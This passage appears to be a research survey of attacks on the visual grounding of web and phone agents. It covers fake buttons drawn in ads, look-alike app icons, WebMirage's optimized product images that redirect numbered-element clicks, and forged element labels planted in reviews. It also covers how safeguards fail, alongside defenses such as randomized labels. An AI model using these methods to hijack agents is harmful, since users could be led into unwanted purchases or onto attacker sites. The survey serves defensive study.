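An advertiser can more simply draw a fake button inside the ad. This requires no search over icon positions, and a click leads straight to the attacker's site. Advertisers have long used this trick on people, such as with false download buttons on software sites.

In *Magnetic Ads*, a course project at the University of Washington, Navot placed ads with imitation controls in screenshots of a shopping-deals site and asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Molmo where to click to get a deal. For each model, Navot needed fewer than five queries to find an ad that worked, and that ad then fooled the model three times out of three.

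The result is based on only nine clicks, with one successful ad per model and three trials each. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%. The request was also vague. It asked where to get a deal, and an ad offering one is arguably a reasonable answer. A request for a specific product's "Add to Cart" button would be a stricter test.

Agents don't click on ads indiscriminately. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) describes a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's Operator on a page with a real "Subscribe" button and ordinary image banners at the side. Each agent clicked the real button in all ten runs. The banners contained nothing that looked like a button, so the test doesn't contradict Navot's. The agents also seemed to prefer elements that the page's code identified as buttons, so an agent that reads the code as well as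 the picture may be harder to fool with a drawing.

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, added manipulative designs to 55 real shopping and service websites and tested five agents and 29 people on them. One design is the disguised ad, a fake button such as "Start building your pizza" with a small "Sponsored" label. Both agents and people avoided several of the more obvious tricks more than 85% of the time, but avoided preselected options, confusing wording and hidden information less than half the time. *SusBench* doesn't list disguised ads in either group, so the rate for these may lie in between.

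An advertiser's main difficulty is guessing which control the agent will look for. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, addressed this by placing a fake cookie pop-up inside an ad banner. Nearly every browsing task requires handling a cookie pop-up early on, so the advertiser can predict this step without knowing much about the task.

The agent had strong protection against planted instructions. A planner wrote the complete plan, including alternatives for different situations, before the agent saw any page, so nothing on a page could add a step. But the plan relied on a separate model to find things on the screen. When a step involved the cookie pop-up, that model could pick a fake one and send the agent to the attacker's site.

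Foerster and colleagues also examined a defense that compares the model's answer with the page's code. The fake pop-up exposed a weakness in this defense, because an attacker who can put code in the banner can make that code support the deception too. Their other proposed check uses a second, independent model to confirm the click. Decoy icons could also get past this check if they fool both models, but the weak transfer of decoy clicks suggests that the two models would often choose different places to click. The agent could treat that mismatch as a warning.

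## WebMirage and attacks on numbered page elements

A fake button drawn inside an ad exists only in the image, so an agent that chooses from a numbered list of elements in the page's code can't select it, though the agent could still select the whole ad. Choosing a number therefore looks safer than predicting a coordinate, and an early experiment on phones seemed to confirm this.

### A look-alike app icon

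In *Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave phone agents tasks that required the Chrome browser, on phones that also had an attacker's app with the word "Chrome" in its icon. Three versions of MobileAgent opened the attacker's app 83.33% of the time, while AppAgent, which uses set-of-mark, never opened it.

MobileAgent first decides to open "Chrome", then uses a small text-recognition model to find that word on the screen. This model can't distinguish an app's name from a word painted on an icon. Even the word "Chrome" on an empty part of the wallpaper fooled the three versions of MobileAgent 92% to 100% of the time. It never fooled AppAgent, probably because there was no numbered element at that spot.

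The numbers may not be the only reason AppAgent can tell the apps apart, since it also reads the phone's own description of the screen, which may help. Two other agents worked from a text list of elements, and an app named "Chrome browser" fooled them half the time. It succeeded when it came before the real Chrome on the screen and failed when it came after. AppAgent had no protection against planted instructions, and a command hidden in a product image worked on it every time.

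### Gaps in the list

An agent can't choose an element that is missing from its list. *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 300 tasks in the business software Salesforce. The open-source parser that listed the page elements missed some types of element entirely, which made many tasks impossible, so the researchers had to change it substantially.

With the improved parser, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 34.67% of the tasks using numbered elements and page text, compared with 27.00% using screenshots alone. When the researchers added human demonstrations of the same or similar tasks, the two set-ups scored almost the same, at 46.15% and 47.69%. Numbering therefore helped this model modestly at best, after a lot of work on a single platform.

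Elements that are on the list often lack a text description. In *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found that only 57.27% of the elements that needed a description had one in AndroidControl, a 2024 dataset of phone screens. Among input controls, such as text fields and checkboxes, the share was 27.21%. When an element has no description, the model has to work out from the picture what the number refers to, so an altered picture can still mislead it.

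*Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) describes a tool that returns the element list and a screenshot together, so the model can fall back on pixels when the list omits or misrepresents a target. This makes the agent more reliable in ordinary use, but it is again exposed to attacks on coordinates whenever it falls back on pixels.

An element list can also contain elements that people don't notice. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Differently*, added decoy controls to 13 phone apps. Some were tiny entries that the agent could read in the list. Others appeared in the screenshot where the phone's camera cutout hides them from the user. Agents chose the decoys 67.2% of the time on average in running apps. However, the attack relies on misleading text, such as a false message that a feature is locked, so it is closer to prompt injection than to an attack on grounding.

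### A label that changes with each page load

Set-of-mark creates extra work for an attacker who alters pixels, because the parser draws its boxes over the altered image and may draw them differently. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with an attack that made agents write and run a malicious program. They put the altered patch where no box would cover it and checked regularly that this was still true. The parser never drew a box there, probably because the perturbation was so small.

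The patches also worked 40% to 98% of the time with a parser not used in the optimization, depending on the setting and the program. With the parser used in the optimization, they worked every time when the model always chose its most probable token. They failed on a model not included in the optimization.

The malicious program is the same text on every page, but an element's number can change each time the page loads, so a click on a numbered element is harder to force.

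Suppose an attacker sells a lamp on a shopping site and wants agents to choose it. On one page load, the lamp is the third result and gets label 3. The attacker optimizes the lamp's photo until the model answers "Click [3]". On the next load, the site ranks the products differently, and the lamp gets label 7. If the photo still makes the model answer "Click [3]", the attack has produced its intended output, but the agent clicks a competitor's lamp.

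WebMirage, which Han and colleagues published in October 2026, uses the correct label for each version of the page. The attacker prepares one altered image before the page loads and can't adjust it afterward.

### Rebuilding the page during optimization

The method first finds the positions on the page where the attacker's image could appear, which Han and colleagues call role slots. Two slots are interchangeable if they hold the same kind of element, such as a product listing, and have nearly the same width and height. The researchers labeled the element types by hand, once for each website.

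At every optimization step, the program builds a new version of the page. It puts the attacker's image in a randomly chosen slot and fills the other slots with ordinary images of the same kind. It then rebuilds the candidate list, looks up the label that the attacker's item has received and writes the desired answer with that label. The objective is to minimize the average loss over these pages:

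L(δ) = − mean over k and z of (1/M) Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, page(δ, k, z), list(k))

Here δ is the perturbation, k is the slot, z is the set of neighboring images, and y₁ to y_M are the tokens of the desired answer, which changes with k.

In the lamp example, the desired answer is "Click [3]" on one load and "Click [7]" on the other. Suppose one version of the photo gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one load and 0.1 on the other. The average loss on the label token is then (0.105 + 2.303) / 2 = 1.20. A version that gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on both loads has an average loss of 0.51. Minimizing the average loss therefore favors a photo that works moderately well on every load over one that works very well on only one.

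A fixed image can't specify a number that keeps changing. It presumably makes its item look like the best match for the request, and the model then reads off the item's current label as usual. Consistent with this explanation, the agents selected the attacker's item only 1.8% to 3.0% of the time on steps where it was visible but irrelevant to the request.

The rest of the page stays the same during optimization, so a redesigned site or a new banner could weaken the attack. These experiments don't measure that effect.

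### Only the tokens that reach the browser

The agent's program uses only a small part of the model's answer. In one example from Han and colleagues, it keeps the label, the type of action and the text value, but discards the reasoning and the click coordinates.

Forcing an agent's whole answer wastes most of the optimization on words that have no effect. Han and colleagues used CodeQL, a tool for analyzing source code, to trace which parts of the answer reach the browser, and targeted only the tokens in those parts. This shortened the target by 87.4% on average across four agent set-ups, from a mean of 88 tokens to 9.5.

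MissClick similarly optimizes only the digits of a coordinate. Like Ran and Zhao, Han and colleagues measured success separately from the optimization, counting an attack as successful only if the browser clicked the attacker's item.

### Success by agent

The researchers tested two web agents, SeeAct and WebVoyager, each with five open models, on shopping, accommodation, tutoring and home-service tasks across 13 public websites. They also tested an agent running CogVLM on a copy of a shopping site in VisualWebArena, a sandbox for web agents. One version of that agent received the candidates as text from the page's accessibility tree, and the other used set-of-mark.

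On the public sites, the researchers swapped one image inside their own browser, so nobody else saw the altered version. They used only tasks that the agent completed correctly without an attack and in which it chose an item other than the attacker's. They perturbed only the attacker's image, with a perturbation budget of 16 out of 255.

The table compares WebMirage with Chameleon, the image attack by Zhang and colleagues, which was the strongest of the three earlier attacks tested.

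| Agent | Tasks | Chameleon | WebMirage, whole answer | WebMirage, action tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 1,710 | 16.7% | 74.5% | 90.0% |
| WebVoyager | 1,710 | 17.9% | 63.5% | 85.4% |
| VisualWebArena, accessibility tree | 540 | 18.4% | 70.8% | 96.2% |
| VisualWebArena, set-of-mark | 540 | 16.6% | 72.6% | 95.8% |

Set-of-mark gave no protection. The attack worked almost equally well whether the agent received its candidates as numbered boxes or as text, probably because the agent still used the screenshot to tell similar products apart.

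Optimizing only the action tokens raised WebMirage's average success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%. But WebMirage was already far ahead of Chameleon's average of 17.4% when it targeted the whole answer, so most of its lead must come from something else. The most likely reason is that it rebuilds the labels, though the two attacks differ in other ways. The whole-answer runs stopped at a limit of 1,500 passes before converging, so longer runs might have narrowed the gap between the two versions of WebMirage.

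This comparison put Chameleon at a disadvantage. Its original target was a command to open a web address, which is the same on every page. Han and colleagues replaced this with a click on a fixed label, which stops being the right target when the page changes. The result therefore reflects the limits of fixed labels more than Chameleon's strength in its original task. With the original target and twice the perturbation budget, Chameleon succeeded between 16.62% and 50.07% of the time in tests by Zhang and colleagues, depending on the model.

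The other two attacks did no better. The first planted a written command to choose the attacker's item and succeeded 4.8% to 9.6% of the time. The second altered an image to make the agent misdescribe the page and succeeded 8.9% to 15.6% of the time.

### Is a number safer than a coordinate?

WebMirage redirected coordinate models' clicks more often than MissClick did, although MissClick could alter the whole screenshot. But MissClick's targets were random elements that usually had nothing to do with the request, while WebMirage's were plausible answers to it, such as another lamp when the user wanted a lamp. Pushing an agent from one suitable product to another should be easier than pushing it from a quantity field to a checkout button.

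Han and colleagues left out agents that output coordinates, and no experiment here attacks the same model in both formats, so we can't tell from this comparison which format is safer.

Numbering page elements may help an attacker whose item competes with similar ones. A model that picks at random from a list of ten products chooses the attacker's item 10% of the time, while a random click on the screen would hit it less often. But numbering protects against text in the wallpaper and buttons drawn inside an image, provided the parser doesn't list them as elements.

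### Pages outside the optimization

The 91.9% average comes from page versions that Han and colleagues used during optimization. They also tested SeeAct on rearranged pages, where the attacker's item had moved to another slot or had different neighbors. In a separate test, they let the agent continue to the end of the task. The percentages below are averages over SeeAct's five models.

| Type of site | Tasks | Pages used in optimization | Rearranged pages | Item chosen and task completed |
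|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 630 | 93.8% | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| Accommodation | 350 | 94.4% | 91.0% | 90.6% |
| Tutoring | 450 | 91.2% | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Home services | 280 | 74.0% | 67.8% | 70.5% |

The attack lost only a few points on rearranged pages. Chameleon never exceeded 12.5% on them with any model.

Larger changes to the page reduced the attack's success more. In a controlled test on 420 retail tasks, each page had four suitable products, one of them the attacker's. The attack succeeded 97.4% of the time when one of the three competitors was new and 91.4% when all three were. With familiar competitors, changing the position of the attacker's product three times lowered success from 96.8% to 85.6%. When the competitors changed as well, success fell to 80.0%. That is still a strong attack, but the figure is probably a better guide to results on a busy shopping site than the headline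 one.

The home-service tasks all came from Care.com, a site for finding caregivers. Han and colleagues suggest that the success rate was lower for these tasks because the site's photos are often smaller and users tend to ask for qualities that a photo doesn't show, such as experience.

Rewording the request had little effect on the attack. When a language model rewrote each request in 30 ways without changing its meaning, its average success rate fell from 94.1% to 89.8%. MissClick, by contrast, needs the user's exact instruction in advance.

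After choosing the attacker's item, SeeAct usually completed the purchase, booking or selection. Across the five models, the agent made the wrong choice in 90.0% of runs and also finished the task in 86.9%. Of the 265 runs in which it made the wrong choice but didn't finish, a login stopped 43.4%, a pop-up stopped 31.7% and network problems stopped 15.5%. The agent drifted away from the attacker's item by itself in only 9.4%.

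### A thumbnail has to be large enough

The attacker's image has to take up a fair amount of the screen. Han and colleagues tested pages with four images of equal size and optimized the attack separately for each size. The last column gives each share of the screen as a square on a 1440 by 900 display.

| Share of the screenshot | Attack success | Equivalent square |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62.8% | 161 pixels wide |
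| 5% | 85.3% | 255 pixels wide |
| 10% | 97.4% | 360 pixels wide |

Even the smallest of these is much larger than an icon or an ordinary button. An attacker could use a product photo for this attack, but a profile picture in a comment thread might be too small.

A smaller perturbation budget also weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. On retail tasks, the attack's success rate was 73.2% with a budget of 8, 93.8% with 16 and 98.9% with 32. Han and colleagues show examples of the altered photos but don't test whether shoppers or site moderators would notice the changes.

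### Older models, and weak transfer to unrelated ones

Han and colleagues regard their results as a worst case for agents built on open models, because the attacker needs the agent's code and the model's weights. They attacked LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, MiniCPM-o, Phi-3-Vision, Qwen2-VL and CogVLM. All six are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the largest has 34 billion parameters. They tested no closed models.

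An image optimized on one model also worked 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on later versions or variants of that model, so an attacker may not need to know exactly which version an agent uses.

Success fell to between 4.5% and 23.8% when the attack was transferred across unrelated model families. Some of these successes could be luck, because an agent that chooses wrongly from a short list will sometimes pick the attacker's item. But the altered image raised the probability of the attacker's command on every model tested, usually by too little to change the click.

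These figures give little reason to expect that an image optimized on LLaVA would control an agent running on GPT-6 Astra or Claude. Results from Aichberger and colleagues hint that an image optimized on several model families at once might transfer better. A single patch they optimized on three related Llama models fooled all three but failed on a fourth from the same series.

### Compression, blur and existing safeguards

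As defenses, Han and colleagues applied JPEG compression, blur or random noise to every product image on the page. They also tested three safeguards from earlier research on web agents. WebSentinel looks for planted instructions in page text, a consistency check compares the agent's interpretation of images with separately written captions, and WebGuard assesses whether a proposed action is risky.

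| Defense | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| Noise up to 8 out of 255 | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| Noise up to 16 out of 255 | 45.7% | 58.5% |
| WebGuard | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| Consistency check | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| WebSentinel | 86.5% | 98.6% |

WebMirage survived compression and blur far better than MissClick, whose redirected clicks fell below 5% after either one. This may be partly because WebMirage's image has to work in many positions, which should make it less dependent on exact pixel values. WebMirage also needs only a small advantage over a few similar items, while MissClick has to produce several correct digits. The researchers didn't optimize the image to survive compression or blur, so an attacker who did would probably have more success.

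The strongest noise halved the attack's success but also made the agent fail 41.5% of ordinary tasks, so it is a poor defense for a shopping agent.

The three safeguards look for things that this attack doesn't need. The attack plants no text for WebSentinel to find. The altered photo still looks like a lamp, so a caption may describe it correctly. Clicking on a product is a normal, low-risk action for an agent whose job is to buy one.

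### Randomized labels

Han and colleagues also designed a defense specifically against WebMirage. At each step, the program replaces the usual short labels with random six-character strings, such as D7F3C9, and uses the same strings to look up the chosen element. This was meant to create too many possible labels for a fixed image to account for.

On the 630 retail tasks with SeeAct, attack success fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 100% to 15.9%.

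This defense probably did not stop the attack itself. With LLaVA-1.5, the attack succeeded 11.8% of the time, while the agent got only 10.8% of its tasks right without an attack. With MiniCPM-o, the rates were 5.5% and 5.3%. Both models apparently struggled to use the new labels at all, whether for the user's item or the attacker's. For the other three models, the attack's success rate was somewhat lower than the agent's accuracy without an attack, so the random labels may have provided a little real protection.

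If WebMirage works by making an item look like the best match, a more capable model might still choose that item by reading its random label. Testing this would require a model that handles random labels well. Han and colleagues suggest training one, and say it's unclear whether random labels would still protect it.

### Forged labels in page data

Random labels are much more useful against an attacker who has to know a label in advance. Choi, Kim and colleagues studied such an attack in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026). It targets agents that receive the page as a text list of numbered elements.

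The attacker posts ordinary user content, such as a product review, that the model mistakes for part of the numbered list of page elements. The false entry describes a harmless button but has the number of a real one, such as "Buy Now". An agent looking for more reviews may choose the false entry, and the program then looks up its number and clicks "Buy Now". The agent receives no new instruction and chooses the entry as a step in the user's task.

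The attack worked on three real web agents. One of them also used element coordinates, and forged coordinates made it click where the attacker chose. So adding a position to each entry doesn't help if the attacker can forge the position too.

All three agents numbered their elements in order, so the attacker could predict a particular button's number. The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because Atlas gives each element a random label when it reads the page. A label of eight hexadecimal characters would have about 4.3 billion possible values.

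Choi and colleagues then tested the same defense on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using synthetic page data. Without random labels, the forged entry succeeded 33.3% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. With random labels, it never succeeded if the attacker guessed wrong or used an ordinary number, but it succeeded 60% to 100% of the time if the attacker had the right label. The defense did not make the models any better at rejecting forged entries with correct labels, so the protection depends entirely on keeping the labels unpredictable.

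Some models accepted a forged entry more often when it had a correctly guessed random label than when it had an ordinary number. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted it 73.3% of the time with the correct random label, compared with 33.3% without the defense. An agent should therefore generate new labels often and avoid exposing them to the page.

Random labels did not reduce these models' accuracy on ordinary requests, which stayed between 97.8% and 100%. Han and colleagues probably measured a heavy loss because their older models were weak, not because the defense has a general problem. Removing suspicious characters from user content cut the forged entries' success rate to between 0% and 26.7%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary requests to between 67.2% and 80.6%, because legitimate content contains many of the same characters.

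One of the three vulnerable agents asked the user to confirm before it clicked, but it told the user only that it intended to click an element, not which one or why. The request would look the same for "Next Page" as for "Buy Now", so it couldn't reveal the attack.

A useful confirmation would name the element the program is about to click. The name should come from the page element the number actually refers to, because a description written by the model could repeat the forged one. This would help less against WebMirage, where the element is a genuine listing of the kind the user asked for, so the user would have to notice that a different lamp suited the request better.

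## Zoom, restyling and other ordinary changes to the layout

The attacks described so far all use a perturbation, patch, icon or label made to mislead the model. Grounding models also miss their targets without an attack, for example when the user has zoomed out or the site has been redesigned. Zhao and colleagues found that blur and similar filters lowered a model's accuracy by at most about 5 points, but these filters don't move any elements. *GUI-Perturbed*, a benchmark published in April 2026, changes the page itself.

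### One page in four versions

The researchers took saved copies of real websites from Mind2Web, opened them in a browser, changed their code and captured new screenshots. The result is 390 steps, each with one correct element, in four versions:

- The original page.
- A restyled page, with a randomly chosen visual style and the buttons in a different order.
- The page at 70% zoom, a common browser setting.
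- The page with smaller text, at 80% of its usual size but no smaller than 11 pixels.

Each step also has a direct instruction that names the element ("Click on 'Submit' button") and a relational instruction that identifies it by its nearest neighbor ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). The researchers checked the steps by hand and dropped any with a wrong target box or an ambiguous instruction in any version.

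The three models tested share a base, so differences between them come from later training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the base model. UI-TARS-1.5-7B adds training on about 50 billion tokens of interface data. GTA1-7B starts from UI-TARS-1.5 and adds reinforcement learning that rewards correct clicks. Each model answered every question twice, once after writing out its reasoning and once directly. The accuracy figures below are averages of the two.

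### What 70% zoom does

| Model | Direct, original | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, original | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |

Zooming out lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points. The drop was statistically significant in 9 of 12 comparisons, though not for Qwen on direct instructions.

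The researchers think the models have memorized where elements usually appear at a fixed scale. When the page was zoomed, they saw models click on whatever now occupied the target's old position. For example, if a page shrinks to 70% of its size with its top-left corner fixed, a button at (1000, 600) moves to (700, 420), but a model that relies on memorized positions may still click near (1000, 600).

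Some of the drop probably occurs simply because zooming out makes targets smaller. At 70% zoom, a 100 by 40 pixel button becomes 70 by 28, about half its former area, so a slightly inaccurate click is more likely to miss. The accuracy figures can't separate this effect from that of position. Position seems to matter by itself, though, since *ScreenHaystack* found weak regions by moving icons without resizing them.

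In *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect on Windows desktops. They placed each screenshot inside a smaller window on a desktop background, as if the user had not maximized the program. Misses rose from 13.5% to 33.1% for OpenAI's Operator and from 20.6% to 38.9% for UI-TARS-1.5. This change shrinks the target, moves it and adds a distracting background all at once.

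If models do click on familiar positions, a page's author could move the usual button and put a different element in its place. None of these experiments tested this.

### "The button above X"

Relational instructions lowered scores far more than zoom did. On the original pages, replacing a direct instruction with a relational one lowered GTA1's score by 27.1 points, Qwen's by 41.9 and UI-TARS-1.5's by 56.0. Some of the drop may come from instructions that were still ambiguous after the manual check, but ambiguity wouldn't explain why the three models did so differently on the same instructions.

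Training on interface data seems to have made the problem with relational instructions worse. UI-TARS-1.5 beats its base model by 4 points on direct instructions but trails it by 10 on relational ones. GTA1's reinforcement learning more than recovered the loss. Writing out the reasoning first helped UI-TARS-1.5, narrowing the gap between direct and relational instructions from 63.3 points to 48.7, but made GTA1 worse in every condition.

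The layout of a page affects how specific an instruction has to be. "The 'Add to cart' button" is enough on a page with one product, but on a page with ten, the user or the planner has to specify which button, often by what is next to it. An attacker who controls the page but not the instructions can therefore add buttons with the same label, making instructions more likely to use the kind of description the agent handles worst. This is an inference from the accuracy figures, and nobody has tested it as an attack.

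Jandial and colleagues tested how often models miss the target when the instruction changes but the screen stays the same. They wrote about 17 valid instructions for one element on each of 100 desktop screens. For example, they might describe the target as the Omega symbol in the Insert ribbon, or as the omega button immediately to the right of "Equation". Across the 1,712 instructions, Operator missed 13.5% of the time, UI-TARS-1.5 20.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 41.2%. With spelling mistakes, synonyms and paraphrases, these models missed less than 5% of the time, but the researchers applied those changes only to the clearest instructions.

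The next step was an automatic search for instructions that make a model fail. GPT-4.1 identifies what made instructions easy when the tested model followed them correctly, then writes harder ones, for instance by referring to a look-alike nearby. It repeats this for up to ten rounds per screen. A final filter discards instructions that describe the target element wrongly.

The researchers ran the search on 50 screens with two models, UGround-V1-7B and ShowUI-2B, and report a success rate of up to 84%. This is the share of failure-causing instructions that were correct descriptions, not the share of screens on which the search broke grounding. For UGround, the paper's other percentages fit 32 correct instructions, which would be 64% of the screens.

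The hard instructions found on UGround were also hard for UI-TARS-1.5, which missed 34.4% of the time, compared with its usual 20.6%. But Operator, the strongest model in the test, missed 12.5%, slightly less than on ordinary instructions.

### Many changed outcomes behind a stable average

Restyling the page barely affected average accuracy, which dropped significantly in only one of 12 comparisons. But the average doesn't show how often individual clicks changed.

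The flip rate is the share of cases in which a hit on the original page becomes a miss on the altered one, or a miss becomes a hit. With three models, two kinds of instruction and two reasoning modes, the 390 steps give 4,680 pairs of outcomes for each kind of change.

| Change to the page | Flip rate | Hit became miss | Miss became hit | Net loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 15.5% | 485 | 241 | 5.2 points |
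| Restyling | 14.9% | 378 | 320 | 1.2 points |
| Smaller text | 10.7% | 267 | 233 | 0.7 points |

Restyling changed almost as many outcomes as zoom did. The average changed little because 320 clicks improved while 378 got worse. *MVP* (2025), which proposes a way to stabilize grounding, also reports that small visual changes flip predictions. It finds the problem worse at high resolution and with small targets.

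A few of these flips may be due to chance. *GUI-Perturbed* reports two sets of results for the unmodified UI-TARS-1.5, with 169 hits lost to zoom in one and 162 in the other. These counts are close, so randomness in the model's answers probably explains only a small part of the flip rate.

For security, the flip rate matters more than the average. This too is an inference, since the researchers didn't test an attacker. A company that redesigns its site isn't trying to confuse agents, so the gains and losses roughly cancel. But an attacker who can choose the layout can try several designs on a copy of the model and publish one that makes the agent click in the wrong place.

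On direct instructions, restyling turned about 7.5% of UI-TARS-1.5's hits into misses, while its accuracy fell by 2.4 points. If each new design had an independent 7.5% chance of causing a miss, trying ten designs would produce at least one miss on more than half of those targets. Real failures surely cluster on the harder targets, which would lower that share. But even a single random design breaks three times as many clicks as one would infer from the change in accuracy, and choosing among designs can only raise that number.

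This attacker would still have to control the page, guess the instruction and have a model that fails in the same places as the agent's. But a scanner would find nothing odd in the published page, because the attack would consist only of a design that the agent handles badly.

### How the clicks go wrong

The researchers also sorted individual failures into types. They don't give a count for each type, but report that spatial errors were the most common.

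Some clicks were inaccurate. A model asked for the "Done" button chose the right element but clicked the wrong part of the screen area around it. In other cases, the model's coordinates didn't match its description. Asked for "Notifications", one model correctly described the entry as sitting in the left sidebar between "Privacy and data" and "Security and logins", then gave coordinates somewhere else. Another correctly named "Interactions" as the link to the left of "Side effects" but clicked a link on the right.

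A reviewer who read only the model's explanation would approve clicks like these last two.

Models also matched text too literally. One clicked the words "First Name" instead of the field beneath them, though this miss may be harmless because clicking a label selects its field on many sites. Another mistook a pale button with faint text for a search box. The researchers call this the white rectangle problem, because the model appears to go by shape, color and position instead of what the element does. An attack that uses a drawn imitation of a button would work for the same reason.

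Reasoning introduced new errors. A model looking for a Verizon image wrote that the image was at the bottom of the product details section, then clicked an unrelated image at the bottom of the screen. In another case, a model that had to click the button above a date decided that a heart-shaped button would save the activity to the user's favorites, although it hadn't been asked to save anything.

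Wrong clicks usually land on another interface element. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind *BAMI*) collected 161,640 predictions from ten grounding models on five datasets. Averaged over the models, 74% to 88% of wrong clicks hit another element, depending on the dataset, compared with about 23% to 39% expected for random clicks outside the target.

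Different models also tended to choose the same wrong element. In 55% to 79% of cases where at least two models were wrong, two or more clicked the same one. In 13% to 28% of cases where at least five were wrong, five or more did. This makes natural mistakes more predictable than clicks on optimized decoys, which rarely carried over to a second model. An attacker could look for elements that several open models click by mistake, and hope that the agent's model does the same. But several of the ten models share a Qwen base, so agreement with an unrelated closed model may be lower.

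### Whole tasks on disturbed screens

A single miss may not matter if the agent notices and tries again. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven agents on 207 web and phone tasks, using 42 kinds of disturbance, including changed fonts, cookie banners, pop-ups with tiny close buttons, slow loading and incoming calls. Each agent had three attempts per task, with ten steps per attempt, and needed to succeed only once.

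Every agent completed fewer tasks than it did on undisturbed screens, with relative losses ranging from 13.8% to 78.6%. The completion rate of the best agent, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and WebVoyager's fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. The phone agent AppAgent had the largest relative loss, falling from 40.0% to 8.6%, but there were only 35 phone tasks, so it went from completing 14 to completing three.

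Changes to appearance and layout caused the smallest relative loss, 16.0%, compared with 26.7% for misleading or contradictory content and 35.3% for disturbances of timing. Some purely visual changes, such as a blurred gray page, had almost no effect. So agents given several attempts seem to recover from much of the instability seen in single-click tests. But they often took different steps. When an agent succeeded both with and without the disturbance, turning one sequence of steps into the other took edits equal to 81% of the original's length on average. Two undisturbed runs would probably differ as well, so the disturbance can't account for the whole difference.

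Under visual disturbances, the three agents that click coordinates lost 6.6% to 12.5% of their completed tasks, while the three that choose from a list of elements lost 20.0% to 62.5%. Wu and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because the agents differ in many other ways, but it does not support the idea that numbered elements make an agent more robust to page changes.

The agents also behaved less safely. The share of runs without an unsafe action fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for Claude Computer Use, running Claude Opus 4.8, and from 100% to 54.3% for AppAgent. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary layout changes, because some of the disturbances are deceptive, such as fake search bars and misleading video thumbnails. A run counts as unsafe if the agent reaches a page announcing that it has been hijacked.

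### Training on varied pages

An obvious remedy is to train the model on many versions of each page. Robotics researchers similarly vary the lighting and textures in a simulator so that a robot doesn't depend on any one appearance.

*GUI-Perturbed* trained UI-TARS-1.5 on restyled, zoomed or small-text pages, but this didn't help. With 6,500 examples, average accuracy on the original pages slipped from 63.3% to 63.1%. With about 25,000 examples and three training passes, it fell to 61.4%. In one set-up, accuracy on zoomed pages with direct instructions dropped from 85.3% to 77.2%. Training on 25,000 ordinary examples from five public datasets didn't improve the model either. Zoom remained about as harmful as before, and two hits still became misses for every miss that became a hit.

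The test used only one model and one training method, LoRA at rank 8, which adjusted just 0.042% of the parameters. The researchers claim only that the default recipe fails, not that training can't work. GTA1's much better score on relational instructions suggests that reinforcement learning may work better, although GTA1 was no more resistant to zoom on those instructions.

ConClick, the training method that Zhang and colleagues built on their study of wrong clicks, also uses LoRA and does improve grounding. Half of its 8,584 training examples mark both the correct element and a wrong one that another model had clicked. The method calculates a score S for each region from the model's attention, which measures how strongly the model links parts of the image to the instruction. One part of the training loss compares the two marked elements:

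L = log(1 + exp(m + S(wrong) − S(correct)))

Here m is the margin by which the correct element's score should exceed the competing element's. With m = 1, the loss is 1.31 if the scores are equal and 0.13 if the correct element's score is higher by 3. The model therefore learns both to output the right coordinates and to distinguish the target from the element most easily confused with it.

ConClick raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 54.7% to 66.0%. Training on the same number of ordinary examples alone raised it to 59.9%, so LoRA itself was not the obstacle. The outcomes may differ because Qwen3-VL-8B is a general model with more to gain, while UI-TARS-1.5 had already been trained on a vast amount of interface data. ConClick's published tests measure accuracy on standard benchmarks, so they don't show whether the method would lower the flip rate on altered pages.

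### Taking a second look

Other repairs leave the model unchanged and run it on the screen several times. Zhang and colleagues developed one such method, BAMI, from their analysis of 50 errors. It addresses the two most common kinds, clicks on an element similar to the target and clicks that narrowly miss the target.

BAMI first has the model guess the target's location on the full screenshot. It then crops the screenshot around that guess, keeping 50% to 70% of the image, so that the target appears larger. Next, it covers the area the model just chose and asks again, which produces two or three candidates. A second model, such as GPT-5, chooses among them using written rules, for example to prefer interactive elements to plain text. Two rounds of this gave the best results.

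On ScreenSpot-Pro, BAMI raised TianXi-Action-7B's accuracy from 51.9% to 57.8%. Using only cropping gave 55.2%, and using only candidate selection gave 54.3%. Weaker models gained more, with UI-TARS-1.5 rising from 40.8% to 51.9% and OS-Atlas-7B from 18.9% to 41.6%. When a local 8-billion-parameter model replaced GPT-5 for candidate selection, TianXi-Action-7B still reached 56.2%.

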